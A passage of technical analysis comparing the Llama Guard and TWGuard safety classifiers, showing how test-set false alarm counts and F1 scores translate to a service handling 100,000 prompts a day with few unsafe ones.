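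Their figures all come from a stored test set of 532 safe and 133 unsafe prompts. Real traffic probably contains far fewer unsafe prompts. In one of their sources, a collection of 21,012 chatbot prompts, annotators confirmed 48 as unsafe, although they checked only those that automatic filters had picked out. The last two columns of the table apply the same error rates to a service that receives 100,000 prompts a day, 200 of them unsafe.

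| Guardrail | False alarms in the test | F1 in the test | False alarms per day | F1 in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 14 | 0.676 | 2,630 | 0.08 |
| TWGuard, trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts | 5 | 0.962 | 940 | 0.29 |
| TWGuard, final version | 1 | 0.965 | 190 | 0.65 |

Both versions of TWGuard would be a large improvement on Llama Guard, as their higher test F1 indicates. But the two versions differ by only 0.003 in test F1, even though one would raise five times as many false alarms as the other. As in the comparison of classifiers with and without reasoning, performance at very low false-positive rates matters most when nearly all requests are harmless.

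The estimate for the final version is based on one false alarm in 532, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 1,000 false alarms a day. The rate in service could also be higher because the researchers drew their safe examples from prompts that automatic filters had rated low in toxicity. Harmless prompts that look offensive are the ones a guardrail is most likely to block by mistake, and they may be rarer in the test than in real use.
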